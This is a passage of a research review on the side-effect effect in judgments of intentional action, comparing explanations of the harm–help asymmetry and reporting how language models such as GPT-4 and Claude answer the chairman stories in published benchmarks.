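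The ratings for help are hard to explain as a bias that careful thought corrects. Zucchelli and colleagues treat "not intentional" as the logical answer to both kinds of story, because the agent was not aiming at the side effect. This assumes the point that distortion and competence accounts dispute. Even if it is right, people who had time and attention to spare rated help as *more* intentional, so thinking made them less accurate. The experiments fit better with Ngo and colleagues' suggestion that the quick answer to the help story is a refusal to give credit. Neither anger nor distraction reliably changed the ratings for harm, so there is little direct evidence that people call it intentional because they are angry or not thinking carefully.

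### What people mean by "yes"

According to the accounts so far, people really believe that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and are wrong. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman doubt that people believe it at all. In ordinary conversation, "he didn't do it intentionally" is an excuse. Someone who thinks the chairman deserves blame and has to choose between "yes" and "no" may say "yes" to avoid seeming to excuse him. This is a pragmatic account, which explains the answer by what people use the words to convey rather than by what the words literally mean. If it is correct, people should stop saying "intentionally" once they have another way to express that the chairman deserves blame.

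In *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?*, Guglielmo and Malle (2010) asked readers of the harm story whether it was most accurate to say that the chairman harmed the environment willingly, knowingly, intentionally or purposefully. Cova reports that 86% chose "knowingly" and 1% chose "intentionally". Taken at face value, this result nearly eliminates the original finding.

But people can choose one description as the best without rejecting the others. Someone who says that "scarlet" describes a coat better than "red" can still agree that the coat is red. Cova tested the method with a story in which the chairman harms the environment as a means to his goal, which almost every philosopher would count as intentional. People rarely chose "intentionally" there either. Unless people think that even a deliberately chosen means is unintentional, the method makes "intentionally" look less acceptable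 than it is.

Guglielmo and Malle also questioned whether the two stories describe the same state of mind. When the chairman says he doesn't care about harming the environment, readers think he has some desire to harm it, but when he says the same about helping it, they think he has almost no desire to help. McGuire reports that when Guglielmo and Malle made the chairman regret the harm, 40% to 59% of people called it intentional, depending on the wording. When they made him welcome the benefit, 56% called the help intentional.

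If perceived desire explained everything, the asymmetry would disappear when people saw equal desire in both stories. Cova, in *Intentional action and the frame-of-mind argument*, points out that in Guglielmo and Malle's own data, the chairman who happily helped the environment and the original chairman who harmed it got nearly the same average rating for desire, 3.67 and 3.55. Yet 56% said that the first acted intentionally, against 87% for the second. This gap of 31 points is about half the size of the one in Knobe's experiment, so differences in perceived desire probably account for part of the asymmetry. But that still doesn't explain why people infer a desire to harm from the chairman's indifference but not a desire to help.

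People may also understand the question differently in the two conditions. *Understanding Side-Effect Intentionality Asymmetries* (Laurent, Reich and Skorinko, 2020) reports four experiments on what people took the question to mean. Those who read about a helpful side effect thought the question was whether the agent was intentionally helping, or why the agent had acted. Those who read about a harmful one thought it was whether the agent had acted intentionally while knowing that harm would follow. On these readings, it is consistent to answer "no" about the helpful side effect and "yes" about the harmful one, because the chairman wasn't trying to help but did know about the harm. *The curious case of side effects* (Paeth, 2019) reports that Laurent had reached a similar conclusion in earlier research with about 1,500 people.

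How people read the question did help to predict their answers. But a person who has just said "yes" may describe the question in a way that makes "yes" the right answer, so the reading could come after the verdict. Laurent and colleagues can explain away the inconsistency, but they don't explain why a single word, "harm" or "help", should change what the rest of the sentence means. If people switch readings because one outcome is bad, then values still affect their use of "intentionally", only at an earlier step.

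McGuire suspects a different artefact, that the asymmetry arises only in imaginary cases. He cites experiments by Feltz and colleagues and by Wellen and Danks, in which people judged real side effects, including ones they had brought about themselves. Both groups found that people judged these quite differently from the side effects in stories, and McGuire concludes that people do not normally use the concept of intentional action as they do when reading about the chairman. If he is right, this is an important limit on what researchers have learned from questionnaires. However, experimenters can hardly have participants cause serious harm, so the real side effects may have been too trivial to produce the usual reaction.

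### The dispute over cancelling the effect

If the pragmatic account is right, people who are given a strong enough way to condemn the chairman should no longer say that he harmed the environment intentionally. Several attempts to cancel the asymmetry this way had failed before Matthew Lindauer and Nicholas Southwood reported a success in 2021.

Lindauer and Southwood thought that earlier studies had not let people condemn the chairman strongly enough. One group read the harm story and rated their agreement with a statement that the chairman had not harmed the environment intentionally, but had done so knowingly, was morally responsible and deserved blame. Two other groups, one reading the harm story and the other the help story, rated only the denial that he had acted intentionally. Their ratings showed the usual asymmetry. But when the statement included the condemnation, people accepted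 the denial about harm roughly as readily as the help group accepted theirs. Lindauer and Southwood concluded that people don't really think the harm was intentional.

That conclusion depends on people having agreed with each half of the long statement. Someone might instead have accepted the whole statement because it was the only way to say that the chairman was to blame. Critics raised this problem in the journal *Synthese* in 2022 and ran three studies to test for it.

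First, they asked 67 people to rank four statements about the chairman, which combined "intentionally" or "not intentionally" with "responsible" or "not responsible". Participants could therefore condemn him just as strongly while denying that he acted intentionally, and the pragmatic account implies that most would do so. Instead, 52% ranked "intentionally" and "responsible" first, and only 21% ranked "not intentionally" and "responsible" first.

 

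Next, 250 people rated their agreement with either one of these statements or all four together. If people call the harm intentional only to express blame, they should do so less when they can see other ways to express it. Their ratings were almost the same whether they saw one statement or four. In the third study, 54 people first rated a statement that the chairman was responsible and deserved blame, then one that he had harmed the environment intentionally. They still tended to agree with the second statement, and none of them agreed with the first while disagreeing with the second.

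The critics concluded that the cancellation was the artefact, rather than the asymmetry. A defender of the pragmatic account could reply that denying intention still sounds like taking back some of the blame, even after a person has expressed it. But that reply makes it hard to say what result would count against the account. The account is also hard to reconcile with the New Jersey sales, where people had little blame to convey.

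Oddly, half of the people in the second study who saw all four statements together agreed both that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally and was responsible, and that he had not harmed it intentionally but was responsible. The critics suggest that "but" may lead people to read "intentionally" in a narrower sense, in which a person must want the outcome or use it as a means. In a wider sense, knowingly causing harm may be enough. This is close to what Laurent and colleagues propose, and it means that we may not be able to tell from a "yes" about the chairman which sense a person has in mind.

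### The company the word keeps

The newest proposal, in the conference paper *The Side-Effect Effect and “Intentionally”* (2026), concerns the word "intentionally" itself. The paper analyses the word's use in a large collection of contemporary American English, where it occurs 7,511 times. It mostly appears alongside violence, deception, theft and other harms, and the adjective it most often precedes is "misleading". Neutral uses, such as "This page is intentionally left blank", are less common, and fewer than 10% of uses are positive.

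The paper offers two hypotheses. One is lexical priming, in which people come to expect a word in the contexts where they usually see it. "Intentionally harmed" would then sound natural and "intentionally helped" slightly wrong, whatever the chairman had in mind. The other is that the meaning of "intentionally" is changing. It may be turning into an intensifier, as "pretty" did in "pretty ugly", or coming to imply blame. In support, the paper notes that people write of someone "intentionally" murdering or deceiving, where the verb already implies intention.

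Nobody has yet tested either hypothesis on people reading the chairman story, and the word counts could have another explanation. People ask whether something was intentional mainly when it has gone wrong, because the answer affects how much blame is due, and they have less reason to ask about a kindness. The word would then appear mostly alongside negative words because of how people think about harm, and the counts would be a result of the asymmetry, or of something that causes it, rather than its cause.

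The lexical account can explain one case that the blame account cannot. Unlike "intentionally fulfilled the law", "intentionally violated the law" is a familiar phrase, which fits the answers about the executive in Nazi Germany. The lexical account has more trouble explaining why fewer people say that the chairman "intentionally harmed the environment" when he regrets the harm, since the phrase is identical. Cova also notes that people are more willing to say that the chairman *desired* to harm the environment than that he desired to help it, and "desire" has no obvious association with wrongdoing.

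A simple test would be to replace "intentionally" with expressions with different histories, in English and in other languages, and see whether the asymmetry shrinks as their association with harm weakens. The test would also work for language models, which learn from text which words tend to occur together. A model could learn the association between "intentionally" and harm without having anything like a wish to blame. But if it had learned only that association, it should still call the harm intentional when the chairman regrets it.

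## Explanations that treat the asymmetry as part of the concept

People are less willing to call the harm to the environment intentional when the chairman regrets it, so they seem to pay attention to his attitude. On a competence account, people also consider norms or values as part of using the concept of intentional action correctly, so judging the two chairmen differently is not a mistake.

The term "competence" comes from linguistics, where it means an ideal speaker's knowledge of a language, leaving aside slips due to poor memory or attention. Iijima and Ota (2014) point out in *How (not) to draw philosophical implications from the cognitive nature of concepts* that competence with a concept does not guarantee true beliefs. People's concept of intentional action could include sensitivity to norms and still lead them to false beliefs.

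Both chairmen express the same indifference, so a competence account needs either another difference between them or a reason why the same state of mind justifies different judgments.

### An attitude measured against a default

In 2010 Knobe proposed that people compare an agent's attitude towards an outcome with the attitude they would expect, much as they consider a height of 150 centimetres tall for a nine-year-old but short for an adult.

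Attitudes towards an outcome run from strong opposition, through indifference, to strong support. The default is the attitude on this scale that people would expect anyone to have, and norms determine where it lies. People expect others to be at least slightly in favour of helping the environment and at least slightly against harming it. They count an outcome as intentional when the agent's attitude is far enough above the default.

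Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scale runs from −5 to +5, with indifference at 0. The default attitude is −2 for harming the environment and +2 for helping it, and a side effect counts as intentional if the chairman's attitude is at least one point above the default. The threshold is then −1 for harm and +3 for help. The chairman is at 0 in both stories, so the harm counts as intentional and the help does not. If he regretted the harm, his attitude might drop to −2, and the harm would no longer count. If he were delighted to help, his attitude might rise to +4, and the help would count. The account can therefore explain both the original asymmetry and the weaker results with regretful and happy chairmen.

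On this account, the two chairmen have the same attitude. They differ only in how that attitude compares with what people expect, which depends on the norms as much as on the chairmen. The comparison does not involve blame, because people can know what attitude to expect before they hear what anyone did.

If people judge attitudes this way in general, the asymmetry should appear with words other than "intentionally". Pettit and Knobe, in *The Pervasive Impact of Moral Judgment*, collected evidence that it does. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement that the chairman "decided" to bring about the side effect averaged 4.6 for harm and 2.7 for help. In another story, an assistant manager at a coffee chain argues for a profitable new procedure that will give employees either more or less work. People were more willing to say that he was "in favour of" making them do more work (3.8) than less work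 (2.6).

The same difference appears even when most people answer "no". In one experiment, 29% said it was the chairman's intention to harm the environment, and nobody said it was his intention to help it. Knobe's account can explain this if an attitude has to be further above the default to count as an intention. But the range of words affected doesn't show that people are judging correctly, because a general bias against the chairman could also affect all these answers.

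Pettit and Knobe expect morality to matter only in intermediate cases. Whether an outcome is good or bad, someone who wants it and brings it about as planned acts intentionally, and someone who causes it through a muscle spasm does not. Skulmowski, Bunge and colleagues (2015), in *Investigating conceptions of intentional action by analyzing participant generated scenarios*, asked people to make up their own examples and found that they mostly associated *unintentional* actions with bad outcomes. This looks like the reverse of the asymmetry, but Pettit and Knobe's account helps to explain it, because most everyday mishaps are both bad and clearly unintentional.

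The account's main weakness is that it doesn't specify in advance which outcomes will shift the default, so a supporter could choose a default that fits almost any result. A fair test has to measure the expected attitude separately from the intentionality judgment.

### Breaking a norm and merely complying with it

Holton (2010), in *Norms and the Knobe effect*, traces the asymmetry to a difference between what it takes to break a norm intentionally and what it takes to comply with one intentionally. As Proft, Dieball and Rakoczy (2019) explain his argument in *What is the cognitive basis of the side-effect effect?*, a person who knowingly breaks a norm breaks it intentionally, because going ahead despite the norm involves deciding to disregard it. A person complies with a norm intentionally only if they are guided by it, meaning that they would have acted differently if the norm had required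 something else.

Speed limits illustrate the difference. A driver who knows the limit is 50 and drives at 70 to get to work on time breaks it intentionally, even if she cares only about being on time. Another driver knows the limit too, but his old van can't go faster than 45. His compliance isn't intentional, because he pays no attention to the limit and would drive just as fast if it were 30.

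The chairman who harms the environment is like the first driver, and the one who helps it is like the second. On Holton's account, only the chairman who causes harm knowingly disregards a norm, and this is relevant to intention even if both chairmen want and care about the same things. Kirfel and Phillips (2022), in *The Pervasive Impact of Ignorance*, provide some support for this emphasis on knowledge. They repeated and extended twelve studies of how breaking norms affects other judgments, and found that the effects depended largely on whether the agent knew about the violation.

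Holton's argument shows that the chairman intentionally breaks a norm against harming the environment, but participants judge whether he intentionally harms the environment, which may be different. A driver who speeds past a school may intentionally break the speed limit but unintentionally wake a baby. To explain participants' judgments, the argument must also assume that when a norm forbids an outcome, people treat knowingly breaking the norm as intentionally bringing about the outcome. This assumption is plausible where the harm is exactly what the norm forbids, but it is close to the asymmetry that the account is meant to explain.

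### What a broken norm reveals

Uttich and Lombrozo (2010), in *Norms inform mental state ascriptions*, argue that people treat a broken norm as evidence about the agent's mind. Someone who wears a black gown to give a graduation speech may wear it only because custom requires it, but someone who wears one in a café must have a reason of their own. Similarly, a chairman who goes ahead with a program that harms the environment must want profit enough to break the norm against such harm. When the program helps the environment, he breaks no norm, so his decision is much weaker evidence of how he ranks the environment against profit.

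Uttich and Lombrozo tested this by changing the norm while keeping the outcome the same. In one story, the chairman's plan has a 25% chance of harming the environment, and the harm occurs. In one version, the industry standard allows any risk below 45%, so he complies. In the other, it allows only risks below 5%, so he doesn't. Other stories used a convention, such as whether a product should be darker or lighter than blue. Across all the stories, 300 students rated side effects that broke the norm as more intentional, and the effect did not differ detectably between moral norms and conventions.

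Changing the industry standard had a small effect. On its own, the chairman story showed no significant difference until Uttich and Lombrozo repeated it with 431 people, whose ratings averaged 4.96 when he broke the standard and 4.42 when he complied. In the same paper, changing help to harm in Knobe's original story raised the average from 1.4 to 5.3, a difference about seven times as large. Uttich and Lombrozo reply that the ordinary norm against harming the environment still applied in both versions, which would also explain why people tended to call the harm intentional even when the chairman complied.

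Their most striking test reversed the norms. A supervillain's henchman robs a bank using a nerve agent that he knows will, as a side effect, either worsen or ease the townspeople's illness. He doesn't care about their health, but his job is to do as much evil as possible. In the matching story, a superhero's assistant uses the agent to stop a robbery. The usual asymmetry appeared in the superhero stories but not in the supervillain stories, where the average intentionality rating was slightly higher for help than for harm. Participants personally still thought the harm was bad. But only eight people read each version, and they had to answer as though they were the supervillain's assistant, so their answers may show how they thought a villain's assistant would talk rather than how they would judge the henchman themselves.

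In a third experiment, 156 students predicted what the chairman would do next. If breaking a norm is more revealing than complying with one, it should change predictions more. It did, as students who had read about the harm expected worse conduct than those who had read about the help. But students also expected worse conduct from the chairman who helped than from a chairman they knew nothing about. Uttich and Lombrozo suggest that indifference to a good side effect also breaks a norm, in which case the helpful chairman's reply reveals something about him too.

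On this account, readers attribute different states of mind to the two chairmen, but the chairmen need not differ. Both may rank profit far above the environment, though only one has the chance to show it. Someone who knew their minds completely would then have no reason to judge them differently. The asymmetry is therefore a reasonable response to incomplete information, and the traditional view of intentional action remains largely intact. The account also predicts that the asymmetry will shrink as readers learn more about what the agents value. In *Testing the rational scientist model of the side-effect effect*, Papadopoulos tried to change the norms that readers applied by giving agents psychiatric diagnoses, and the first results were contrary to prediction.

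### Costs and deeper values

The philosopher Edouard Machery suggested that the asymmetry does not depend on morality. In his two stories, retold by Econlib (2007), a man named Joe wants the largest smoothie in the shop. In one, he learns that it comes in a commemorative cup, and in the other, that the price has gone up by a dollar. In each case, he doesn't care. Neither outcome is morally good or bad, but most people said that Joe did not get the cup intentionally and did pay the extra dollar intentionally.

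Machery's explanation is that people see an outcome as intentional when there is a "trade-off between a cost and a benefit", as *The free cup and the extra dollar* (2011) puts it. Joe accepts paying an extra dollar to get his drink, but the cup is free. The two chairmen would likewise face different choices, because one accepts harm to the environment as the cost of higher profits, while the other gives up nothing when the program helps the environment.

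The smoothie stories are weaker evidence than they first appear. Joe pays the extra dollar to get the drink, so paying is a means to his goal, whereas the environmental harm is a side effect of pursuing profit. It's also unclear whose losses matter, since a chairman who doesn't care about the environment loses nothing by his own standards when he harms it.

Mallon's *Knobe versus Machery* found the asymmetry in cases where the agent faces no trade-off. Uttich and Lombrozo describe one of these cases, in which a terrorist plans to harm Americans and knows that his plan will also harm Australians in one version, or help orphans in the other. He thinks either side effect would be good, so neither is a downside for him. People still said that he harmed the Australians intentionally but did not help the orphans intentionally.

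Phelan and Sarkissian (2009), in *Is the ‘Trade-off Hypothesis’ Worth Trading For?*, also offer evidence against Machery. One of their earlier stories, which Uttich and Lombrozo discuss, creates the opposite problem. A city planner decides to clean up pollution, although he feels awful that the plan will increase joblessness. This is a clear trade-off, and people thought the joblessness was bad, but they did not say he caused it intentionally. Knobe's account explains this easily, because the planner is as reluctant as people would expect.

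In the philosopher Chandra Sripada's account, as Skulmowski and colleagues summarise it, people consider an agent's central traits when they decide whether an action was intentional. Sripada distinguishes these deeper values, which make up what he calls the deep self, from passing wishes and immediate aims. People judge an outcome intentional when it fits the deeper values. Readers see the chairman as someone who puts profit above nature, so harming the environment fits his values and helping it does not.

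On Sripada's account, the chairmen can have identical values and still differ in whether the outcome matches those values, which is relevant to intention. Intentional action still depends on the agent's mind, but on more of it than beliefs and immediate aims. The experiment with 24 stories gives the account some support, because the students' ratings shifted to match the agent's character. But the asymmetry remained even for good agents, which is hard to explain if people look only for such a match. The case of the supervillain's henchman is also a problem, since harming people ought to fit his values much better than helping them. So is the smoothie case, which doesn't seem to involve anyone's deeper values.

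### Unjust laws and arbitrary rules

Most people said that the executive in Nazi Germany intentionally violated a law used to persecute people. This is hard to explain with an account based on readers' moral judgments. Presumably most readers thought that everyone should want to violate such a law. On the simplest version of Knobe's account, the default attitude toward violating it would then be positive, the executive's indifference would fall below that default, and people would call the violation unintentional.

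Knobe responded that the relevant judgment may be fast, automatic and unconscious. Readers might register "breaking the law" as bad before they consider what the law is for. This would save the account but also make the default harder to measure, because people could not simply report it. The default might instead come from what the people around the executive expect of him.

The case is much easier for Holton to explain. The executive knows that the law applies to him and disregards it, so he violates it intentionally, however vile the law is. When he fulfils the law, he isn't guided by it, so he doesn't fulfil it intentionally. Uttich and Lombrozo can say that breaking the law reveals more about the executive than obeying it does, since he risks punishment. Machery can treat the same risk as a cost. Sripada would have to explain why violating the law fits the executive's values better than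 fulfilling it, when he doesn't care about the law either way.

Arbitrary rules provide a cleaner test, because readers have no moral opinion about them. Rakoczy, Behne and colleagues (2015) used such rules to test four- and five-year-olds in *The Side-Effect Effect in Children Is Robust*. Earlier studies had found the asymmetry in children of this age, but had described the agent's attitude differently in the two conditions. In one story, a boy brings a frog to a girl's house. He does it "just for himself" if the frog would make her happy, and "anyway" if it would upset her. "Anyway" suggests that he considered her feelings and ignored them.

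Rakoczy and colleagues used the same wording for both. In one story, Anna wants to let a mouse out of its cage to play with it. She learns that a bunny will come out too, but she doesn't care. Some children heard that the bunny's escape made a baby happy or frightened. Others heard about Filla Land, a place with funny rules, where bunnies either are or are not supposed to run around the room. The children then said whether Anna had let the bunny out intentionally.

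The 46 children in the main analysis said "intentionally" more often when the side effect frightened someone or broke a rule, and the type of norm made no detectable difference. With only 23 children for each type, though, the study could have missed a moderate difference between them. About half of the children's answers in these cases were "yes", so the asymmetry was weaker than in most adult studies. Still, the result makes it less likely that the asymmetry depends on adult ways of hinting at blame, which children of this age have not fully learned. The children may still have been reacting morally, since a five-year-old may think that breaking any rule is naughty.

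Proft and colleagues compared four explanations. In their stories, Snoj lives on the planet Zeik and buys fertiliser to make his tree grow. He knows it will also affect nearby flowers but doesn't care. In one pair of stories, the fertiliser either kills a neighbour's flowers or makes more of them grow. In the other pairs, it produces either blue or yellow flowers. Depending on the pair, a rule allows only yellow flowers, everyone happens to grow only yellow ones, or all the flowers on the planet are naturally yellow.

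Separate groups of German participants answered different questions about these stories. If an explanation is right, answers to the question that tests it should differ in the same stories as the intentionality ratings do.

| Question | Neighbour's flowers | Official rule | Common practice | Natural regularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did Snoj do it intentionally? | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.1 | −0.3 (ns) |
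| Ought he to buy the fertiliser? (Holton) | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 (ns) | 0.7 (ns) |
| Was it surprising? (Uttich and Lombrozo) | 0.8 (ns) | 1.0 | 0.7 (ns) | 1.2 |
| Can one blame him? (blame accounts) | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.2 (ns) | −0.2 (ns) |
| What attitude do people on Zeik have? (Knobe) | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | −0.4 (ns) |

*Difference between the norm-breaking and norm-keeping versions, in points on a 7-point scale. Positive numbers are in the direction the explanation predicts; "ns" means not statistically significant.*

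Only the expected attitudes follow the same pattern as the intentionality ratings. Proft and colleagues then tried to create an asymmetry in the one setting that had lacked one. They told 80 people that all flowers on Zeik were yellow, that Snoj's fertiliser would produce blue ones, and that most people there would be either reluctant or excited about blue flowers. The average intentionality rating was 4.4 when most would be reluctant and 3.2 when most would be excited.

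This is the best direct evidence for Knobe's account, but it doesn't rule out the others. The pattern in the table rests on four settings, and the test of whether the asymmetry differed among them just missed significance. When asked what *other people on Zeik* would say Snoj ought to do, participants saw a norm in all four settings, though it was weakest for the natural regularity. Holton's account therefore does better if the relevant norm is the one in the agent's own society. Surprise is also only a rough measure of how much an action reveals. The final experiment told readers that people would be reluctant about blue flowers, which gives them both a new default and a reason to blame Snoj, so it can't separate the two.

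### When the reader doesn't care

If a default comes from norms, people who take a norm less seriously should show a smaller asymmetry. Liao, Sun and colleagues (2018) tested this with Chinese students in *Intensity of Caring About an Action’s Side-Effect Mediates Attributions of Actor’s Intentions*. They measured how much the reader cared about what the side effect affected, while keeping the agent's attitude the same.

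In the first experiment, students considered nine events, such as lost job opportunities or damage to the relationship between two companies, and chose which they would care about most and least. They then read stories about both. For the events they cared about most, 55% said that the agent intended the harmful side effect and 8% said that he intended the helpful one. For those they cared about least, the figures were 22% and 24%, so the asymmetry disappeared.

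But these were different stories, so something else about them might explain the result. The second experiment avoided this problem by giving 81 students both versions of the chairman story and asking them to rank the same nine events, including harm to the environment.

| How much the reader cares about the environment | Intended the harm | Intended the help |
|---|---|---|
| Little (15 students) | 13% | 20% |
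| Moderately (50 students) | 34% | 6% |
| A lot (16 students) | 63% | 6% |

Two of these groups are very small, and 13% of 15 students is only two people. Overall, just 36% said the chairman intended the harm, far fewer than in most studies. This may be partly because the question, as translated, was whether the agent "intended" the side effect. Pettit and Knobe report that people are less willing to agree with this than with the claim that the agent brought it about "intentionally". Liao and colleagues did not measure blame, and someone who cares about the environment will probably blame the chairman more.

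Even so, the results raise a difficulty for Knobe's account, because they leave it unclear whose expectations set the default. They suggest that the default depends on the reader's own values. If so, two people could agree on everything about the chairman's mind, disagree about whether he harmed the environment intentionally, and both be using the concept correctly. But in the stories about Nazi Germany and Zeik, the expectations of the agent's own society seem to matter more. Unless the account settles this, it will be hard to say which verdict it predicts when readers and agents live by different norms.

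## Whether language models give the human answers

Most of the language models that researchers have tested on Knobe's stories show an asymmetry in the same direction as people's, but in several models it is larger because their answers vary less than people's do.

### GPT-3.5 and the order of the options

*Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2023) reports an early test in which an OpenAI model of the GPT-3.5 generation was given 14 of the Many Labs 2 studies, about 1,000 times each, at a temperature of 1. The researchers planned to analyse the answers like human data, but couldn't do so for six of the studies, including Knobe's, because at least 99% of the answers to a central question were identical. They called this the "correct answer" effect, since the model answered questions of opinion almost as uniformly as if they had one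 correct answer.

The uniform answers about the chairman concerned blame and praise, so they don't show whether the model judged that he had acted intentionally. Half of the 1,040 runs used the harm story and half used the help story. Each run offered seven options, from no blame or praise to "a lot". Park and colleagues then repeated the test with the options in reverse order.

| Order of the options | "A lot of blame" for harm | "A lot of praise" for help |
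|---|---|---|
| From none to a lot | 100% | 99% |
| From a lot to none | 94% | 3.5% |

With the answer options in their original order, the model gave the greatest possible praise to a chairman who didn't care about the environment, which people rarely do. With the order reversed, 96% of the answers gave him no praise. Park and colleagues suggest that the model favoured the last option in a long list. That fits the answers about praise, but most of the answers about blame stayed at "a lot" even when that option moved from last place to first.

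The model's blame for the harm was therefore fairly stable, while its praise for the help depended on the layout of the question. Across both orders, blame averages about 6.8 out of 7 and praise about 4.1, a difference in the human direction. The original order alone would have shown almost no difference. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found the same kind of problem in other work on moral judgment, and concluded that earlier findings about models could not be upheld because the presentation of the options had biased them.

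### Four models and a hundred answers each

Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, asked about intention directly. They collected 100 answers to the chairman study from each of four fine-tuned models: OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini Pro, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and Meta's Llama 2 Chat. In each run, the model was given either the harm or the help story, rated blame or praise from 0 to 6, and then said whether the chairman had acted intentionally.

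GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1 said the main character had acted intentionally every time they got the harm story, and never when they got the help story. Among 50 Germans reading either version, four or five would have disagreed with the majority. Almeida and colleagues had set the models' temperatures high, including 1.2 for GPT-4, to get more varied answers, so low temperatures can't explain the uniformity.

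Llama 2 also showed the asymmetry, but more weakly. Almeida and colleagues measured its size with Cramér's V, which is 0 when the story makes no difference to the answers and 1 when it determines them. V was 1.00 for the three uniform models and 0.39 for Llama 2. Knobe's percentages correspond to a V of about 0.59, and those from the German survey to about 0.83. All four models therefore showed an asymmetry in the same direction as people's, but it was larger than people's in the three uniform models and probably smaller in Llama 2. An odds ratio can't be calculated for the uniform models because it would require dividing by zero.

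GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 blamed the chairman more for the harm than people did, and also praised him more for the help. Claude 2.1 distinguished much less between the two stories in its ratings of blame and praise, and all its praise ratings were exactly 3. Yet its answers about intention were as extreme as GPT-4's, so a model can have an unusually small difference between blame and praise but an unusually large one in its judgments of intention.

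These ratings also varied less than people's. The standard deviation for blame averaged 0.30 across the models, compared with 1.32 for people. For praise, it averaged 0.77 for the models and 1.41 for people, although Gemini Pro's praise ratings varied more than the human ones. This lower variation inflates Cohen's d, which reached 11 for the difference between one model's blame and praise ratings on a scale six points long.

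Uniform answers also appeared outside the chairman case. In another of the eight studies that Almeida and colleagues repeated, people and models judged whether deceiving someone was forbidden, permissible or obligatory in nine versions of three stories. Between 10% and 40% of people departed from the expected answer, depending on the version, while GPT-4 gave the same answer every time in six of the nine versions.

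Fine-tuning may increase the asymmetry, since *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) found it weak in pretrained models and stronger in their fine-tuned versions.

### A score for whether the effect exists

In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 12 classic experiments using language models in place of the participants. One is Knobe's, with both the chairman and lieutenant scenarios. They ran ten models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek V3.2, and collected 78 answers for the chairman and 42 for the lieutenant, matching the original numbers of participants.

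The benchmark's main measure, the Probability Alignment Score, compares what the human data and the model's data imply about whether an effect exists. For each statistical test, Liu and colleagues calculate a Bayes factor, Λ, which measures how many times better the data fit an effect than no effect. If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the effect exists is π = Λ / (1 + Λ). Writing π_h for the human data and π_a for the model's, the score is:

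π_h × π_a + (1 − π_h) × (1 − π_a)

The score is the probability that the effect exists in both people and the model, or in neither. The full version also gives a score near zero to a model with a clear effect in the wrong direction.

For yes-or-no answers, Liu and colleagues approximate the Bayes factor as Λ ≈ exp((χ² − ln n) / 2), where n is the number of answers and χ² is the chi-square statistic, which grows with both the gap and n. Knobe's chairman result has a chi-square of about 27, so Λ is about 90,000 and π_h is almost exactly 1. A model's score on this question is therefore almost equal to π_a. The table applies the formula to invented results with 78 answers.

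| "Intentionally", harm | "Intentionally", help | Gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 points | 0.10 |
| 60% | 40% | 20 points | 0.35 |
| 68% | 32% | 36 points | 0.95 |
| 75% | 25% | 50 points | 1.00 |
| 100% | 0% | 100 points | 1.00 |

A model with a gap of 50 points, slightly smaller than the gap in Manhattan, gets the same score as a model whose answers never vary. The score tests the gap's direction well, but once the gap is clear, it gives almost no information about the gap's size or the spread of answers.

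On Knobe's experiment, four of the models scored an average of 0.968. Across all 12 experiments and all ten models, the average was only 0.397. Most scores were close to 0 or 1, so models tended either to reproduce a result clearly or to miss it. They did worst on economic games, with an average of 0.343, and better on the four experiments from social psychology, with 0.464. Knobe's experiment is one of those four, and one of the easiest of the 12 for models to reproduce.

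Liu and colleagues also score effect sizes, with 1 meaning that the model's effects match the human ones in both relative and absolute size. The highest score was 0.265, although about 0.93 was possible given sampling error. Models were particularly poor at matching which effects are larger or smaller in people. But this score pools all the experiments, so it doesn't show how far the gap for the chairman was from the human one.

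Researchers have also tried to make models' answers more varied by giving each run a different identity. Park and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a dilemma about pushing a large man in front of a trolley to save five people. They told it to answer as people of randomly chosen ages, religions, levels of education and other traits, and it still answered all 982 times that pushing him was impermissible. Liu and colleagues found that adding an age, a gender and an education raised the average alignment score by 0.033, and that adding a life story brought no further improvement overall.

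Other sources of variety didn't help either. Liu and colleagues varied the temperature on only one model, and it had no consistent effect. Drawing each answer from one of the ten models at random made the scores worse. But the score measures agreement about conclusions, so these results don't show whether any of the methods brought the spread of answers about the chairman closer to the human spread.

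### Whether the models already knew the answer

The models may have succeeded on Knobe's experiment because it was in their training data. Liu and colleagues assume that all 12 experiments were, and they ran two checks on whether this explains the scores. For comparison, they used an economic game in which one player decides how much of ten dollars to send to another, the experimenter triples that amount, and the second player decides how much to return.

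The first check used two rewritten versions of the materials. The paraphrased version changed the wording and sentence structure but kept every person, thing, number and answer option. The anonymised version replaced the names of people, places and institutions with general descriptions. Four models answered each version three times.

For the second, they showed models the original materials and asked whether they recognised the source and could name its authors or the type of experiment. DeepSeek V3.2 could do this for Knobe's experiment every time, while OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120b could do it only 5% of the time.

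| Check | Knobe's experiment | Economic game |
|---|---|---|
| Score with original wording | 0.968 | 0.352 |
| Score when paraphrased | 0.924 | 0.321 |
| Score when anonymised | 0.916 | 0.345 |
| DeepSeek V3.2: recognised the source | 100% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V3.2: score | 0.998 | 0.293 |
| GPT-OSS-120b: recognised the source | 5% | 65% |
| GPT-OSS-120b: score | 0.997 | 0.353 |

These results make it unlikely that the models reproduced the asymmetry only because they had memorised Knobe's exact sentences. They also show that being able to name an experiment is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to reproduce its result. Liu and colleagues conclude that recognising the experiment doesn't explain where models succeed and fail.

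The checks are much weaker evidence that models would show the asymmetry without prior exposure to Knobe's experiment. A paraphrase that keeps every person and thing still has a chairman who cares only about profit and a program that harms or helps the environment. Anonymising changes even less, since the chairman story names nobody and the only name in the lieutenant story is Thompson Hill. Anyone who knew the original stories would recognise both versions.

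The scoring can also miss large changes in the size of a gap. If paraphrasing had halved a model's gap for the chairman from 100 points to 50, its score on that question would still have rounded to 1.00. The small drop in the scores shows that the asymmetry survived the paraphrasing, but the answers may have changed considerably.

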